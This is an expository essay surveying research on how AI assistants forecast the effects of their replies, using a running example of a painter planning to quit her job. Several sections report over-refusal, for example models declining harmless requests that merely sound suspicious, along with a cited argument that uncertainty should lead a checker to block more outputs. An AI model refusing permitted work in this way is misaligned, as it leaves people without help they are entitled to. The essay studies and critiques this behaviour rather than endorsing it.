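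These audiences only state a preference. The Foresee and Act procedure in *Social World Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) predicts what the other person will think and do. It drafts one reply, has a language model predict the next state of the conversation, and revises the draft. The prediction follows a fixed format that lists the situation, what each person can observe, what they do and what they privately think. In the painter's case, the prediction might be that she takes "brave" as approval and starts drafting her letter, which would give the assistant a reason to add a question.

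Zhou and colleagues tested this on Sotopia's hard scenarios, using models that are now old, with GPT-4o as the partner. The method raised goal scores in most combinations of models, by up to 18 percent, though a few combinations stayed level or got worse. The gain was larger when the characters were competing than when they were cooperating. GPT-4.1 was much better than Llama 4 at conducting the conversation (6.04 against 4.52), but the two models' predictions were about equally useful (6.34 and 6.36). So a model that handles a conversation badly may still predict it well enough to help another model.

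Foresee and Act never compares candidate replies, and it doesn't predict how the recipient will respond to the revised reply before sending it. Some of its benefit may come simply from revising the draft.

### Rewarding a reply for what comes later

A question about savings achieves nothing by itself. Its value depends on the answer and on what the assistant can do with it, so a developer who rewards each reply separately will tend to undervalue it. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, deal with this by rewarding a reply for the conversation it leads to. If $h$ is the conversation so far, $m$ the reply, $g$ the user's goal and $F$ a possible continuation, the reward is

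$$MR(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{F \sim P(F \mid h,\, m)}\big[R^*(h, m, F \mid g)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over continuations. The program samples several continuations, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user, scores each whole conversation with $R^*$, and takes the mean. $R^*$ combines success at the task with a rating for interactivity, and subtracts a penalty for length. The simulation stops after a few turns to save computation.

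One example in the CollabLLM paper is a request for a program that splits a text file into words. The original model writes the program at once and adds steps the user didn't request, such as removing common words. CollabLLM first asks which method the user prefers. A judge that looked only at the immediate reply rated the program higher. Both replies scored zero on task success, because the program was wrong and the other reply only asked a question. The reward based on simulated continuations was clearly higher for the question, especially when the simulation covered two or three turns.

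Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small and now old model, in this way to produce CollabLLM. They then asked 201 participants to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of three assistants. Among users of the original model, 39.3 percent rated document quality "very good," compared with 56.9 percent of CollabLLM's users. CollabLLM's users were also 17.6 percent more satisfied and took 10.4 percent less time. The third assistant was the original model with an instruction to ask questions, and one participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over." CollabLLM's users took 15.6 percent less time than that assistant's users.

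This is good evidence that practice on simulated users can benefit real ones, at least in writing tasks where they and the assistant want the same thing. It is weaker evidence that the simulated users were realistic, because a crude simulator may be enough to teach a model to ask before it writes. The training also led the model to ask a little too often. On a separate set of questions, CollabLLM asked for clarification in 53 percent of ambiguous cases, up from 16 percent, but it answered only 72 percent of the clear questions directly, down from 90 percent.

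### How simulated users differ from real ones

All these methods depend on the simulated recipient reacting as a person would. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, checked this against about 1,000 real conversations with chatbots in 16 areas, from job applications to mental health. They gave seven user simulators the same tasks and compared the simulated conversations with the real ones on eight dimensions. Six of the simulators were made by prompting GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3 with two personas each, one generic and one detailed. The seventh, UserLM, was trained on real users' messages.

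| Dimension | How the simulated users compared with real ones |
|---|---|
| Intent | They more often wanted guidance on a method or an analysis. Real users mostly wanted information or a finished text. |
| Feedback | They praised the chatbot much more. |
| Emotion | They showed more emotion, often joy. |
| Identity | They revealed more about their relationships, past and plans. |
| Knowledge | What they seemed to know matched real users better in job applications than in general health, where real users' knowledge was more specific. |
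| Length | Prompted models wrote 309 to 2,102 words per conversation and UserLM 90. Real users wrote 150. |
| Language | Prompted models used a vocabulary about twice as varied or more, and UserLM a much narrower one. |
| Errors | Four of the six prompted simulators made less than a third as many language errors. UserLM made slightly more than real users. |

The researchers measured the gaps with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of proportions and is 0 when the sets are identical. For feedback, it was 6.7 for UserLM and between 25.4 and 45.4 for the prompted models. UserLM had an advantage because some of the real conversations came from a collection it had trained on. GPT-5.2 with a detailed persona came slightly closer than UserLM on emotion, and UserLM failed to reproduce how much sadder people sound when they write songs and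 poems than when they think up brand names.

When given a detailed persona, models playing the user differed more from real users in how much they disclosed. For GPT-5.2, the distance rose from 58.0 to 91.5, and the other two models showed the same pattern. Ye and colleagues found that a profile helped a model rate how a user had felt, but a model that has to speak as the user apparently recites the profile.

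These differences also distort lookahead. A simulated painter who praises every reply would make "That's a brave decision" look safer than it is. If she also mentions her savings unprompted, the question about savings looks redundant, and the assistant may never ask the real painter, who might not bring them up. This error changes the ranking of candidate replies because it favours those that collect no information, whereas an error that affected all candidates equally would not.

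The real conversations may not represent how people use chatbots now, as the researchers acknowledge. All the simulated users talked to GPT-4o-mini, while the real users had talked to various other chatbots, so a few of the differences may be due to the chatbot.

### Predicting a group and predicting a person

A simulator with unrealistic manners could still predict which of two messages people will prefer. The study of simulated audiences tested this by measuring how often GPT-4 preferred the message with the higher average human rating. Guessing would give about 50 percent agreement. GPT-4 reached 78 percent for an office worker sharing secrets with a colleague and between 63 and 67 percent in four other scenarios, but only 53 percent for haggling over a price. Agreement was 43 percent for a teenager telling a white lie about his date's outfit and 41 percent on the dating app.

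In those last two scenarios, the messages GPT-4 preferred had lower average ratings than the ones it rejected. The white lie is probably the closest of the eight scenarios to the painter's case, since the speaker has doubts about a choice the listener is pleased with.

These figures are for averages of about 20 ratings per message, from people who imagined being the audience. They don't show how well GPT-4 would predict one particular person's rating, or what anyone would do in real life. As with feelings, being right on average isn't enough. Suppose that 30 out of 100 users resign within a month. One forecaster gives everyone a probability of 0.30. Another gives 0.70 to 30 users, 21 of whom resign, and 0.13 to the other 70. Both forecasts add up to about 30 resignations, but only the second would help an assistant decide which users to slow down.

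The Brier score measures the difference. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the person resigned and 0 if not:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better, and the two forecasters score 0.21 and 0.14. Researchers need outcomes for each person to calculate the score, and none of the lookahead studies above collected them.

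It isn't clear how much a model gains from knowing who the person is. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch et al., 2026) reviews two persuasion experiments with different results. In one, tailoring political arguments to people's demographics or initial attitudes had only a small effect compared with factors such as the size of the model. In the other, messages that ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones, and also affected how much people were willing to pay or donate. The difference could be due to the kind of information used or to the subject matter.

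### Whether people follow a chatbot's advice

Trials that follow people after the conversation give some idea of how often advice leads to action. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 2,302 people, run at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Participants talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an older model, about a personal matter such as their health, career or relationships. Later, 75 percent reported following its advice, but the advice did not improve their well-being. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked two weeks after the conversation, and the rate was still 60 percent for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations.

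An assistant that treated its replies as mere text would therefore badly underestimate how often people act on them. But the 60 percent figure comes from people's reports of their own behaviour, and some may have wanted to seem consistent. Some would also have done the same thing without any advice. So 60 percent is not the probability that the painter resigns if the assistant encourages her. In an invented example, 20 out of 100 users would resign this week if left alone. The assistant tells all 100 to wait, and 84 follow the advice, but 80 of them would have waited anyway, so the advice changed what four people did.

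The rate also depends on the advice. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rarely adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification. "That's a brave decision" isn't a recommendation, so the painter could resign or stay without going against it.

In a Google DeepMind trial, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. The chatbot either remembered earlier conversations, knew people's survey answers, or had no personal information about them. People felt closer to it and found it more useful mainly because they used it repeatedly, not because it was personalised. However, the type of personalisation did affect how receptive they were to advice and how much they disclosed. A forecast for someone who talks to the assistant every evening may therefore need to differ from one for a first-time user. Asking the chatbot for advice could also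 affect how willing people said they were to ask others, and a friend's opinion might change what the painter does next.

Even when people act, the benefit can be small. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a well-being app in which users became calmer and avoided a decline in another kind of positive feeling seen in the control group. Both effects were tiny (standardised coefficients of 0.04), and negative feelings did not change. The researchers suspect that the app also helped people feel they belonged because it encouraged them to do things in the real world, such as thanking someone. If so, a forecast that covered only the chat would miss much of the effect.

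Some researchers have people keep records of what they do instead of relying on their memory. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) describes a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot in which participants logged their meals every day. The researchers checked the logs automatically for gaps and implausible entries, sent reminders, and paid participants with vouchers. Nobody collects records this way from the users of an ordinary assistant.

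### The chance that the painter resigns this week

To estimate this chance, the assistant would first need a base rate, the share of people sending such a message who resign within a week. The rate for all employees would be far too low, since most of them haven't announced a decision to quit. The rate at which people follow advice wouldn't work either, because it covers many kinds of action and a longer period. The period matters because the painter may be certain to resign, but not until June.

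The assistant would then adjust the base rate $p_0$ for what it knows about her. A convenient way is to work with odds:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \times L_1 \times L_2 \times \dots$$

Each $L$ is how many times more common a clue is among people who resign within the week than among those who don't. Multiplying them assumes the clues are independent, which is rarely quite true. Suppose the base rate is 10 percent, she has already drafted the letter ($L = 3$), and her employer will pay her a bonus at the end of the month ($L = 0.2$). The odds fall from 0.111 to 0.067, a probability of about 6 percent.

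Finally, the assistant needs to know how each reply would change her odds of resigning. If "That's a brave decision" multiplied the odds by 1.5 and the question about savings multiplied them by 0.8, her chance of resigning would be 9 percent after the first and 5 percent after the second. With a base rate of 30 percent instead of 10, the same multipliers would give 28 and 17 percent. So the assistant can't tell how much its choice of words matters without knowing how likely she was to resign in the first place.

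All these numbers are invented, and the assistant can learn almost none of the real ones from her two sentences. It could ask about her savings, her notice period and whether she has chosen a date, but it can't get the base rate or the effect of its own words from her.

A language model could guess what a recipient will do next from its training text, but its guesses would probably be biased. Zhou and colleagues point out that written accounts tend to mention only notable events. Someone who quits a job to paint may well write about it, while someone who announces the plan on Friday and is back at work on Monday has less reason to. A model that learned from such accounts would overestimate the chance of resignation.

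To correct this, the assistant would have to find out what happened. Chu and colleagues reserve the highest level of their classification for systems that gather new evidence and revise their model of the world when its predictions fail. An assistant that never hears from the painter again can't learn whether its prediction failed. It could predict an 80 percent chance of resignation in every such conversation, be wrong most of the time, and receive the same data as if it had been right.

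Relying on the users who come back can be worse than having no feedback. Suppose 40 out of 100 users resign from their jobs, and a quarter of them return to talk about it, compared with one in twenty of those who stayed. Ten of the 13 users who return will have resigned, so an estimate based on them would put the resignation rate at 77 percent instead of 40 percent.

Problems that show up in the conversation are easier to correct. In a pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues read the conversations, noticed that the chatbot sometimes heightened the emotion, and changed its instructions before the main trial. A transcript of the painter's conversation, however, would not show that she had resigned.

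An assistant with a memory could ask her a week later, and a developer could contact users who had agreed to it. Either would have to record the original forecast and choose at random between replies that both seemed acceptable, as in the test of predicted feelings. To detect a difference as small as 9 against 5 percent, either would need to know what happened to about 630 users for each reply, assuming the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm and 80 percent chance of finding a real effect.

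## Predicting effects beyond the conversation

The last step of the chain is the effect on people who have not read the assistant's reply. If the painter resigns on Monday, her partner may have to cover the rent alone, her employer will need a replacement, and a friend who also paints may decide to resign too.

Researchers have studied this step mainly to prevent harm. Much of their work tests whether a model answers or refuses a request based on what the answer would lead to or on how alarming the request sounds.

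### Requests that sound more or less dangerous than they are

Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, use the term consequence-blindness for judging a request by how it sounds and not by what answering it would cause. They give every request two labels. Semantic risk, $s$, is 1 if the wording sounds dangerous and 0 if it doesn't. Outcome risk, $o$, is 1 if a full answer could cause real harm and 0 if it couldn't. This gives four kinds of request. The Python question below is adapted from the paper, and the other examples are invented:

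| | A full answer is harmless ($o = 0$) | A full answer could cause harm ($o = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds harmless ($s = 0$) | "Which white is best for mixing skin tones?" | "Where should I put the charcoal barbecue to heat my studio overnight?" |
| Sounds dangerous ($s = 1$) | "How do I kill a frozen Python process?" | "How do I poison my landlord?" |

Burning charcoal gives off carbon monoxide, which can kill people in a closed room. A model that reacted only to wording would handle the paint and landlord questions correctly, but it would refuse to explain how to stop a frozen program and would tell the painter where to put the barbecue. A safety test therefore needs requests that sound more or less dangerous than they are.

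Wu and colleagues built such a test, CB-Bench, from 600 requests in 150 groups of four. Each group contains a harmful and a harmless question on the same topic. Each question appears twice, once with a background sentence that makes it sound innocent and once with one that makes it sound suspicious. GPT-4o wrote the requests, and the researchers filtered them by hand.

They tested 12 open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Every model made at least one of the two possible errors in more than 38 percent of the relevant cases. The table shows three ordinary models, each followed by its closest counterpart among the reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer:

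| Model | Answered harmful requests that sounded innocent | Refused harmless requests that sounded suspicious | Combined score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0% | 42.7% | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 83.8% | 8.7% | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57.1% | 26.7% | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (reasoning) | 67.6% | 9.3% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 20.3% | 38.2% | 0.23 |
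| Qwen3-30B-Thinking (reasoning) | 18.1% | 57.5% | 0.32 |

The combined score is the average of two products. The first is the rate of harmful answers times how harmful they were, and the second is the rate of needless refusals times a rating of helpfulness.

In all three pairs that Wu and colleagues compared, the reasoning model had the worse combined score, which supports their conclusion that reasoning models are consistently more consequence-blind. They attribute this mainly to excessive refusal, but only the Qwen3 reasoning model refused more harmless requests than its counterpart. The two DeepSeek models, which learned to imitate a larger model's reasoning, refused far fewer harmless requests than their counterparts and answered more harmful ones. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, showed a similar pattern. The differences may have more to do with each model's safety training than with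 reasoning itself.

The rate for harmful requests covers only questions that the model refused when they sounded suspicious, so it may be based on few questions if the model seldom refuses. GPT-4o also did the scoring, and its harmfulness ratings agreed with people's for only 57 percent of a sample of answers, although the human raters agreed with one another for only 61 percent. The refusal rates are more reliable than the combined score, because judges agreed much more often on whether a model had refused.

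Telling Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model, to consider consequences made it more cautious with both harmful and harmless requests. It fulfilled only 6.3 percent of plainly harmful requests, down from 35.3 percent. On XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that contain alarming words, it answered 65.6 percent without any instruction, 50.0 percent when told to analyse the real-world consequences, and 45.7 percent when told to assess the safety of the request first.

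Finetuning gave a better balance on XSTest. Wu and colleagues built a dataset, CS-Chain-4k, from 2,400 harmful requests and 1,600 harmless but alarming ones. A larger Qwen model wrote the answers, with instructions to reason about foreseeable consequences and to refuse only when the harm would be clear, direct and unavoidable. After training on this dataset, Qwen2.5-7B answered 70.6 percent of the XSTest requests. Mistral-7B's rate fell slightly, from 70.7 to 67.9 percent.

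On CB-Bench itself, however, the finetuned Qwen model refused 53.2 percent of the harmless requests that sounded suspicious, up from 26.0 percent. It answered 16.7 percent of the harmful ones that sounded innocent, down from 60.6 percent. The results on the two tests probably differ because XSTest uses alarming words in innocent situations, whereas the suspicious requests in CB-Bench come from users who seem to have done something wrong or to be planning it. Qwen apparently learned that alarming words can be harmless, as in a question about killing a process, but not that it can safely explain the law to a user who seems suspicious.

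Much of the change also came from safety training in general. When the researchers trained Qwen on the same requests with ordinary safety reasoning, it answered 68.4 percent of the XSTest requests and refused 55.0 percent of the harmless CB-Bench ones. Reasoning about consequences improved each figure by only about two percentage points.

Wu and colleagues also looked for a representation of outcome risk inside Qwen2.5-7B. They trained a probe on requests whose wording matched their risk, then tested it on requests whose wording didn't. The probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in the middle layers, but less well in later ones. The researchers infer that the model registers the risk without consistently acting on it. But the harmless questions in CB-Bench typically concern laws or ethics, while the harmful ones ask how to do something, so the probe may have detected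 the type of question instead of the risk.

### Hazards that nobody mentions

The barbecue question mentions the barbecue, but sometimes only a picture reveals the danger. Suppose the painter instead sends a photograph of her studio, with the windows shut and a lit barbecue in the corner, and asks how to make the room cosier for visitors. Wen and colleagues built OOD-MMSafe from 455 such pairs, each combining an innocent question with a picture that shows why an ordinary answer could lead to harm.

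GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-32B scored the replies. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model completely failed to identify the hazard. In one variant the researchers rewrote the question to state a malicious intention, and in another they gave the model a written safety policy for that category of danger:

| Model | Original question | Openly malicious question | Original question with a policy |
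|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.7 | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.5 | 1.5 | 7.7 |
| o4-mini | 52.5 | 0.2 | 31.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 53.6 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 67.5 | 8.1 | 16.7 |

Newer models have since replaced the leading ones in this table. All five models could usually recognise the hazard once prompted to look for it, which suggests that they often had the relevant knowledge and didn't use it. But giving a model a policy written for one category also gives it part of the answer. Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate rose to 40.9 percent with extended thinking.

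These rates don't show how often models miss hazards in everyday use, because the researchers selected cases in which leading models had failed. Every picture in the set also contains a hazard, so a model that warned about everything would do well at identifying hazards. The highest failure rate among closed models was 61.5 percent, for Doubao-1.6. The abstract gives 67.5 percent, but that is the rate for Qwen3-VL-4B, an open model.

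Wen and colleagues then trained models to behave as if the policy were always present. If $C$ is the policy, $s_t$ the text so far and $a_t$ the next token, the token's reward depends on

$$r_t = \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, C) - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to the token. A token that becomes more probable once the model sees the policy, such as the start of a warning about fumes, has a positive $r_t$. Combined with a reward for the whole reply, this training reduced Qwen3-VL-4B's failure rate from 67.5 to 5.7 percent. Training on two existing sets of safety preferences raised it to 69.0 and 78.7 percent. Part of the improvement may be specific to this kind of test, since 1,583 of the training examples came from the same process that produced the benchmark.

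### A search through future events

Recognising that a barbecue is dangerous takes one causal step. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, try to follow advice through many steps and out into society. Their procedure works like this:

1. A model drafts a reply. The user's request and the draft form the root of a graph.
2. An event model, which can be the same language model, lists events that could follow. It then lists what could follow from those events, and so on, one level at a time. This order, called breadth-first search, covers near events before distant ones.
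3. The event model labels each event with a likelihood (low, medium or high), a time horizon (days, months or years) and a severity (low, medium or high).
4. The search stops at a set depth, or when every event on the latest level has a low likelihood.
5. The system ranks the events by likelihood and severity, keeps the top ones, and identifies groups of people whom each event would affect, for better or worse.
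6. The event model describes how each group would be affected and what would worry its members.
7. The original model revises its draft using these descriptions and a summary of the main events. The system can then repeat the whole procedure.

For "That's a brave decision", the graph might include these invented events:

| Event | Follows from | Likelihood | Horizon | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
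| The user hands in her notice | The reply | Medium | Days | Medium |
| Colleagues take over her work | Her notice | High | Days | Low |
| The household can't pay the full rent | Her notice | Medium | Months | High |
| Her partner takes a second job | The unpaid rent | Medium | Months | Medium |

The system would probably keep unpaid rent as a predicted effect and identify the partners of people who leave their jobs as an affected group. These partners might worry most that nobody consulted them. The revised reply could then ask whether the painter and her partner have worked out how to pay the rent.

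One weakness is that each label gives an event's likelihood only if the earlier events have already happened. If "high" means 70 percent, the fourth event in a chain of events all labelled "high" has an overall chance of only 24 percent. A "medium" event on the first level might have a chance of 40 percent, yet a ranking by labels could put it below that fourth event. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the system doesn't model the uncertainty of these transitions. It also examines one draft at a time, so it can't show whether the painter would have resigned regardless of what the assistant wrote.

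To test the method, Sun and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, to generate 100 prompts that look harmless but could lead to harm if somebody acted on the answer. A language model then proposed long-term consequences for each prompt, and human annotators checked whether the reasoning led to a plausible harm before assigning the final label. The researchers report an improvement of over 20 percent in recognising such prompts. But the annotators saw the model's forecast before they judged, so the labels may partly reflect what language models tend to predict.

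They also had GPT-4o compare replies on three existing safety benchmarks. Vicuna-13B, an old model without safety restrictions, wrote the replies, and GPT-4o-mini predicted the events. The revised replies won 92, 76 and 54 percent of the comparisons against replies produced by a debate between several copies of a model. Most requests in these benchmarks are obviously harmful, so a high win rate is weak evidence of the ability to foresee distant effects.

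The paper includes only one comparison with real events. The researchers described the situation behind the Volkswagen emissions scandal without naming the company or the year. In their scenario, an engineer asks for help with software that detects an emissions test and changes how the engine runs. The first draft of the reply offered to help. The event model then predicted an investigation and a public outcry, and the revised reply advised against the plan. This is weak evidence of foresight, because the scandal was almost certainly covered in GPT-4o-mini's training text, and the description is easy to recognise even without the name.

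Nobody checked whether the predicted events later occurred, but Sun and colleagues inspected the simulated events for mistakes. Of the errors they found, 71.6 percent were causal, such as an event that would not follow from the one before it. A good forecast also doesn't guarantee a better reply. In one example, the predicted consequences were reasonable, but the revised reply still gave advice to someone planning a robbery.

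### One reply for everyone who sends the message

Many people send messages like the painter's. If two of them write the same words and the assistant knows nothing else about either, it has no basis for treating them differently. Its choice of reply is in effect a policy, a rule that applies to everyone who sends that message. If $q_k$ is the share of senders in situation $k$, and $V_k(r)$ is the value of reply $r$ for one of them and the people around them, the average value of the policy is

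$$V(r) = \sum_k q_k\, V_k(r)$$

Suppose that 100 people write that they have decided to live off their paintings. For 99 of them, a kind word is slightly pleasant and changes nothing else. The remaining person has no savings and a large debt, and encouragement leads her to resign and lose her home. The values below are invented and measured against receiving no reply:

| Reply | Each of the 99 | The one at risk | Total |
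|---|---|---|---|
| "That's a brave decision" | +1 | −300 | −201 |
| "How many months of expenses have you saved?" | +0.5 | +10 | +59.5 |
| "I can't advise you on this" | −0.2 | 0 | −19.8 |

A system that predicted only the most probable outcome would be right about 99 readers out of 100 but still choose the worst reply. Even if the harm were less extreme, the question about savings would be better as long as "brave" did more than 39.5 units of harm to the reader at risk. If a million people send the message, 10,000 of them are in her position.

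A simulation can easily miss her. If a system simulates 20 randomly chosen senders, there is an 82 percent chance that none of them is at risk. It would need to simulate about 300 to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one who is. The estimate would still be wrong if the simulator never produced people with large debts.

The table adds up gains and losses across people. Some moral philosophers object to this, arguing that no number of slightly cheered readers can make up for one person losing her home. They would reject "brave" if it put anyone's home at risk, even if a billion people enjoyed reading it. But this principle would rule out many ordinary things, such as selling ladders, unless it allowed for how small each person's risk is.

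Adding up the predicted effects of single conversations can also give the wrong total because people affect one another. Recommending a particular gallery to one painter may be sensible, but if an assistant recommends it to 10,000 painters, the gallery can't exhibit them all and the advice becomes useless. A forecast for a single conversation wouldn't reveal this. Copies of one model can make such a mistake in every conversation at once, so it can mislead far more people than a human adviser with a few clients would.

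### What developers ask their models to weigh

Two leading developers have published documents describing how their models should behave. In Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, the company names several considerations that affect how much weight Claude should give to a possible harm:

- how probable the harm is, given the plausible reasons for a request;
- how much difference Claude's help makes, for example if the information is freely available anyway;
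- how severe the harm is, and whether anyone can reverse it;
- how many people it affects;
- whether Claude would cause the harm directly or help a person who then causes it.

A calculation of expected value includes the probability, the severity and the number of people affected. To estimate the difference it makes, Claude also needs to forecast what would happen without its help. If the painter at risk had an even chance of resigning and losing her home anyway, the harm due to "brave" would be 150 units instead of 300, and the total would rise from −201 to −51.

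The formula doesn't include whether Claude is the direct cause, since the painter's partner is equally short of rent either way. Anthropic treats that as a question of responsibility, just as a locksmith who breaks into a house is more to blame than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does unasked, so telling the painter to resign when she only wanted help with a packing list would be worse than answering her "Thoughts?" badly.

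Anthropic also warns that because Claude talks with so many people, nudging them towards Claude's own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. When the company published Claude's constitution in January 2026, its announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (2026), conceded that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the constitution.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the purpose of the company's own framework, the Model Spec. The version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), states three goals: to prevent models from causing serious harm to users or others, to give developers and users useful models, and to protect the company from legal and reputational damage. OpenAI acknowledges that these goals can conflict and tells its models to follow a chain of command, which ranks instructions by priority. Like Anthropic,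 it admits that its models don't yet fully behave as the document describes.

Both documents require a model to consider people outside the conversation. But a model can't determine how probable a harm is from a list of considerations or an order of priority, so under either document it has to make that forecast itself.

### Where the forecast may stop

The painter's resignation could affect her employer, her successor, the successor's family and so on without end. A careless act can also have endless consequences, so courts in England and many other countries limit liability for negligence to kinds of harm that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen.

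Two cases about the same fire show how this works. In 1951 the ship *Wagon Mound* spilled oil into Sydney Harbour, which caught fire and damaged a wharf and two other ships. In 1961 the Privy Council, then the highest court of appeal for such cases, held that the wharf's owners could not recover their losses because, on the evidence, nobody could reasonably have foreseen that the oil would burn on water. Five years later it ruled for the ships' owners, who had presented different evidence showing that a competent engineer would have seen a small risk of fire. The court reasoned that the crew should not have ignored even a small risk, since they could have avoided the spill without expense.

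Some foreseeable risks are small enough to ignore. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a ball hit out of a cricket ground injured a woman in the road. Balls had reached the road only about six times in thirty years and had never hurt anyone there, and the House of Lords held that the club had not been negligent.

Applied to the assistant, this standard would make the forecast much shorter. It would have to consider that a household might run out of money, but not predict the month or the amount, because a court asks about the kind of harm and not its exact course. It could ignore what happens to her successor's family. And because a question about savings costs almost nothing, even a small risk to the household would be a good reason to ask it. (Whether a developer is legally liable for a chatbot's advice is a separate matter.)

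The instruction behind CS-Chain also mentions foreseeable consequences, but it is much more permissive. It allows a refusal only if the harm is unavoidable. The painter's household could avoid trouble if she found other work, so "That's a brave decision" would easily pass.

Foreseeability is harder to apply to a policy than to a single piece of advice. If one person in a hundred is at risk, a careers adviser with one client may have no reason to suspect that the client is that person. A developer whose model answers a million such messages can foresee that thousands of the senders are at risk, even if it can't tell which ones. The standard also depends on what a reasonable person knows, but a language model has read far more than any adviser and usually knows much less about the person it is advising.

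A more practical rule is to stop once further steps are unlikely to change the choice of reply. In the invented table, the question about savings is 260.5 units ahead of "brave", so effects on the employer would have to be enormous to reverse the order. If the two replies were only one unit apart, looking further might be worthwhile. Sun and colleagues' rule is to stop when every new event is unlikely, which is riskier. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing a home counts as unlikely, so the search could end just before it reached the worst consequences.

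### Weak theories and cautious decisions

Worden doubts that anyone will ever predict wider effects precisely. A good theory in physics explains many observations with few assumptions, applies within known limits, and usually makes predictions with a known margin of error. He argues that theories in history, psychology and economics generally lack these features. A theory of human behaviour might even imply that people are unpredictable.

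He therefore thinks a system that checks an AI's outputs should consider many theories of society and give each a probability. Its forecasts would cover a broad range of outcomes, so it would have to block more of the AI's proposed actions.

Suppose the predicted harm from a reply follows a bell curve centred on zero, where negative values are benefits. A checker blocks any reply with more than a 1 percent chance of causing over 3 units of harm. If the standard deviation is 1 unit, that chance is 0.13 percent and the checker allows the reply. If weaker theories double the standard deviation to 2 units, the chance is 6.7 percent and the checker blocks the reply, although the expected harm is zero in both cases.

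An assistant that maximised expected value would treat the two forecasts alike, so Worden's conclusion also requires that large harms matter more than equally large benefits. That assumption is reasonable for an irreversible harm such as a death, but less obviously so for a disappointing exhibition.

Worden may also underestimate how predictable large groups can be. If each of 10,000 senders has an independent 1 percent chance of losing their home, the number who do will usually be between 80 and 120, even though nobody can say which ones. Insurers rely on this. But the developer would first have to know that the chance is 1 percent, and the losses might not be independent, since a recession could cause many senders to lose their homes at once.

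The main objection to more caution is that refusing to help has consequences too. A person who can't get an answer about a medicine may take the wrong dose, and the painter may turn to someone who flatters her. If theories of society are too weak to predict what a reply would cause, they are also too weak to show that a refusal is safe. The finetuned Qwen model refused over half of the harmless requests that sounded suspicious, which shows how much help more caution could withhold. Anthropic rejects help offered in a "refuse-if-in-doubt way". People follow chatbots' advice often enough for good advice to matter as well as bad.

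Uncertainty is therefore a stronger reason to give a reply that leaves options open than to refuse. The painter can still resign next week if the assistant asks about her savings and proves too cautious, but she may not be able to get her job back if it wrongly encourages her to resign.

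## What changes when the model acts on its forecast

An assistant acts on its forecast when it asks about savings because it predicts what the word "brave" might lead to. The forecast then affects the events it describes, so acting on it can make it turn out wrong or right.

### Predictions that defeat themselves

Suppose a program predicts whether it will call the painter brave or ask about her savings, and then always does the opposite. Its prediction can never be correct, however much it knows about itself. An assistant could also make its own prediction wrong for a good reason, for example if it predicts that it will flatter her and then decides not to.

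The problem changes if the program predicts a probability. Let $p$ be the predicted chance that it says "brave", and $F(p)$ the actual chance once it has made that prediction. The prediction is correct only at a fixed point, where $F(p) = p$. If $F(p) = 1 - p$, the only fixed point is 0.5. A prediction of 0.3 makes the actual chance 0.7, and correcting the prediction to 0.7 makes the actual chance 0.3, so repeating this correction never reaches 0.5.

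A fixed point must exist if $F$ is continuous, meaning that the actual chance never jumps when the prediction changes slightly. The difference $F(p) - p$ can't be negative at $p = 0$ or positive at $p = 1$, so it must be zero for some $p$ from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to any finite number of possible replies. If $F$ jumps, there may be no fixed point. For example, if a program says "brave" when $p$ is below 0.5 and asks about savings otherwise, the actual chance might be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so it never equals the prediction.

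Economists discussed this problem long before language models existed. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) recounts Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people react to them. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that forecasts can influence events and still be right on average. Perdomo shows how to find such forecasts efficiently by letting the forecaster randomise, even when a small change in the forecast makes the outcome jump. The program above could predict 0.49 half the time and 0.51 the other half. It would then say "brave" half the time, matching its average prediction of 0.5, and a test too coarse to separate 0.49 from 0.51 would find no error.

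Perdomo also proves that such forecasts can be worthless. If the painter's chance of resigning always equalled whatever the assistant predicted, every forecast would be right on average. But a forecast of 0.5 would have a Brier score of 0.25, while forecasts of 0 and 1 would both score a perfect 0. An assistant that chose its forecasts only for accuracy would therefore push her firmly toward either staying or resigning, and the choice between them would be arbitrary.

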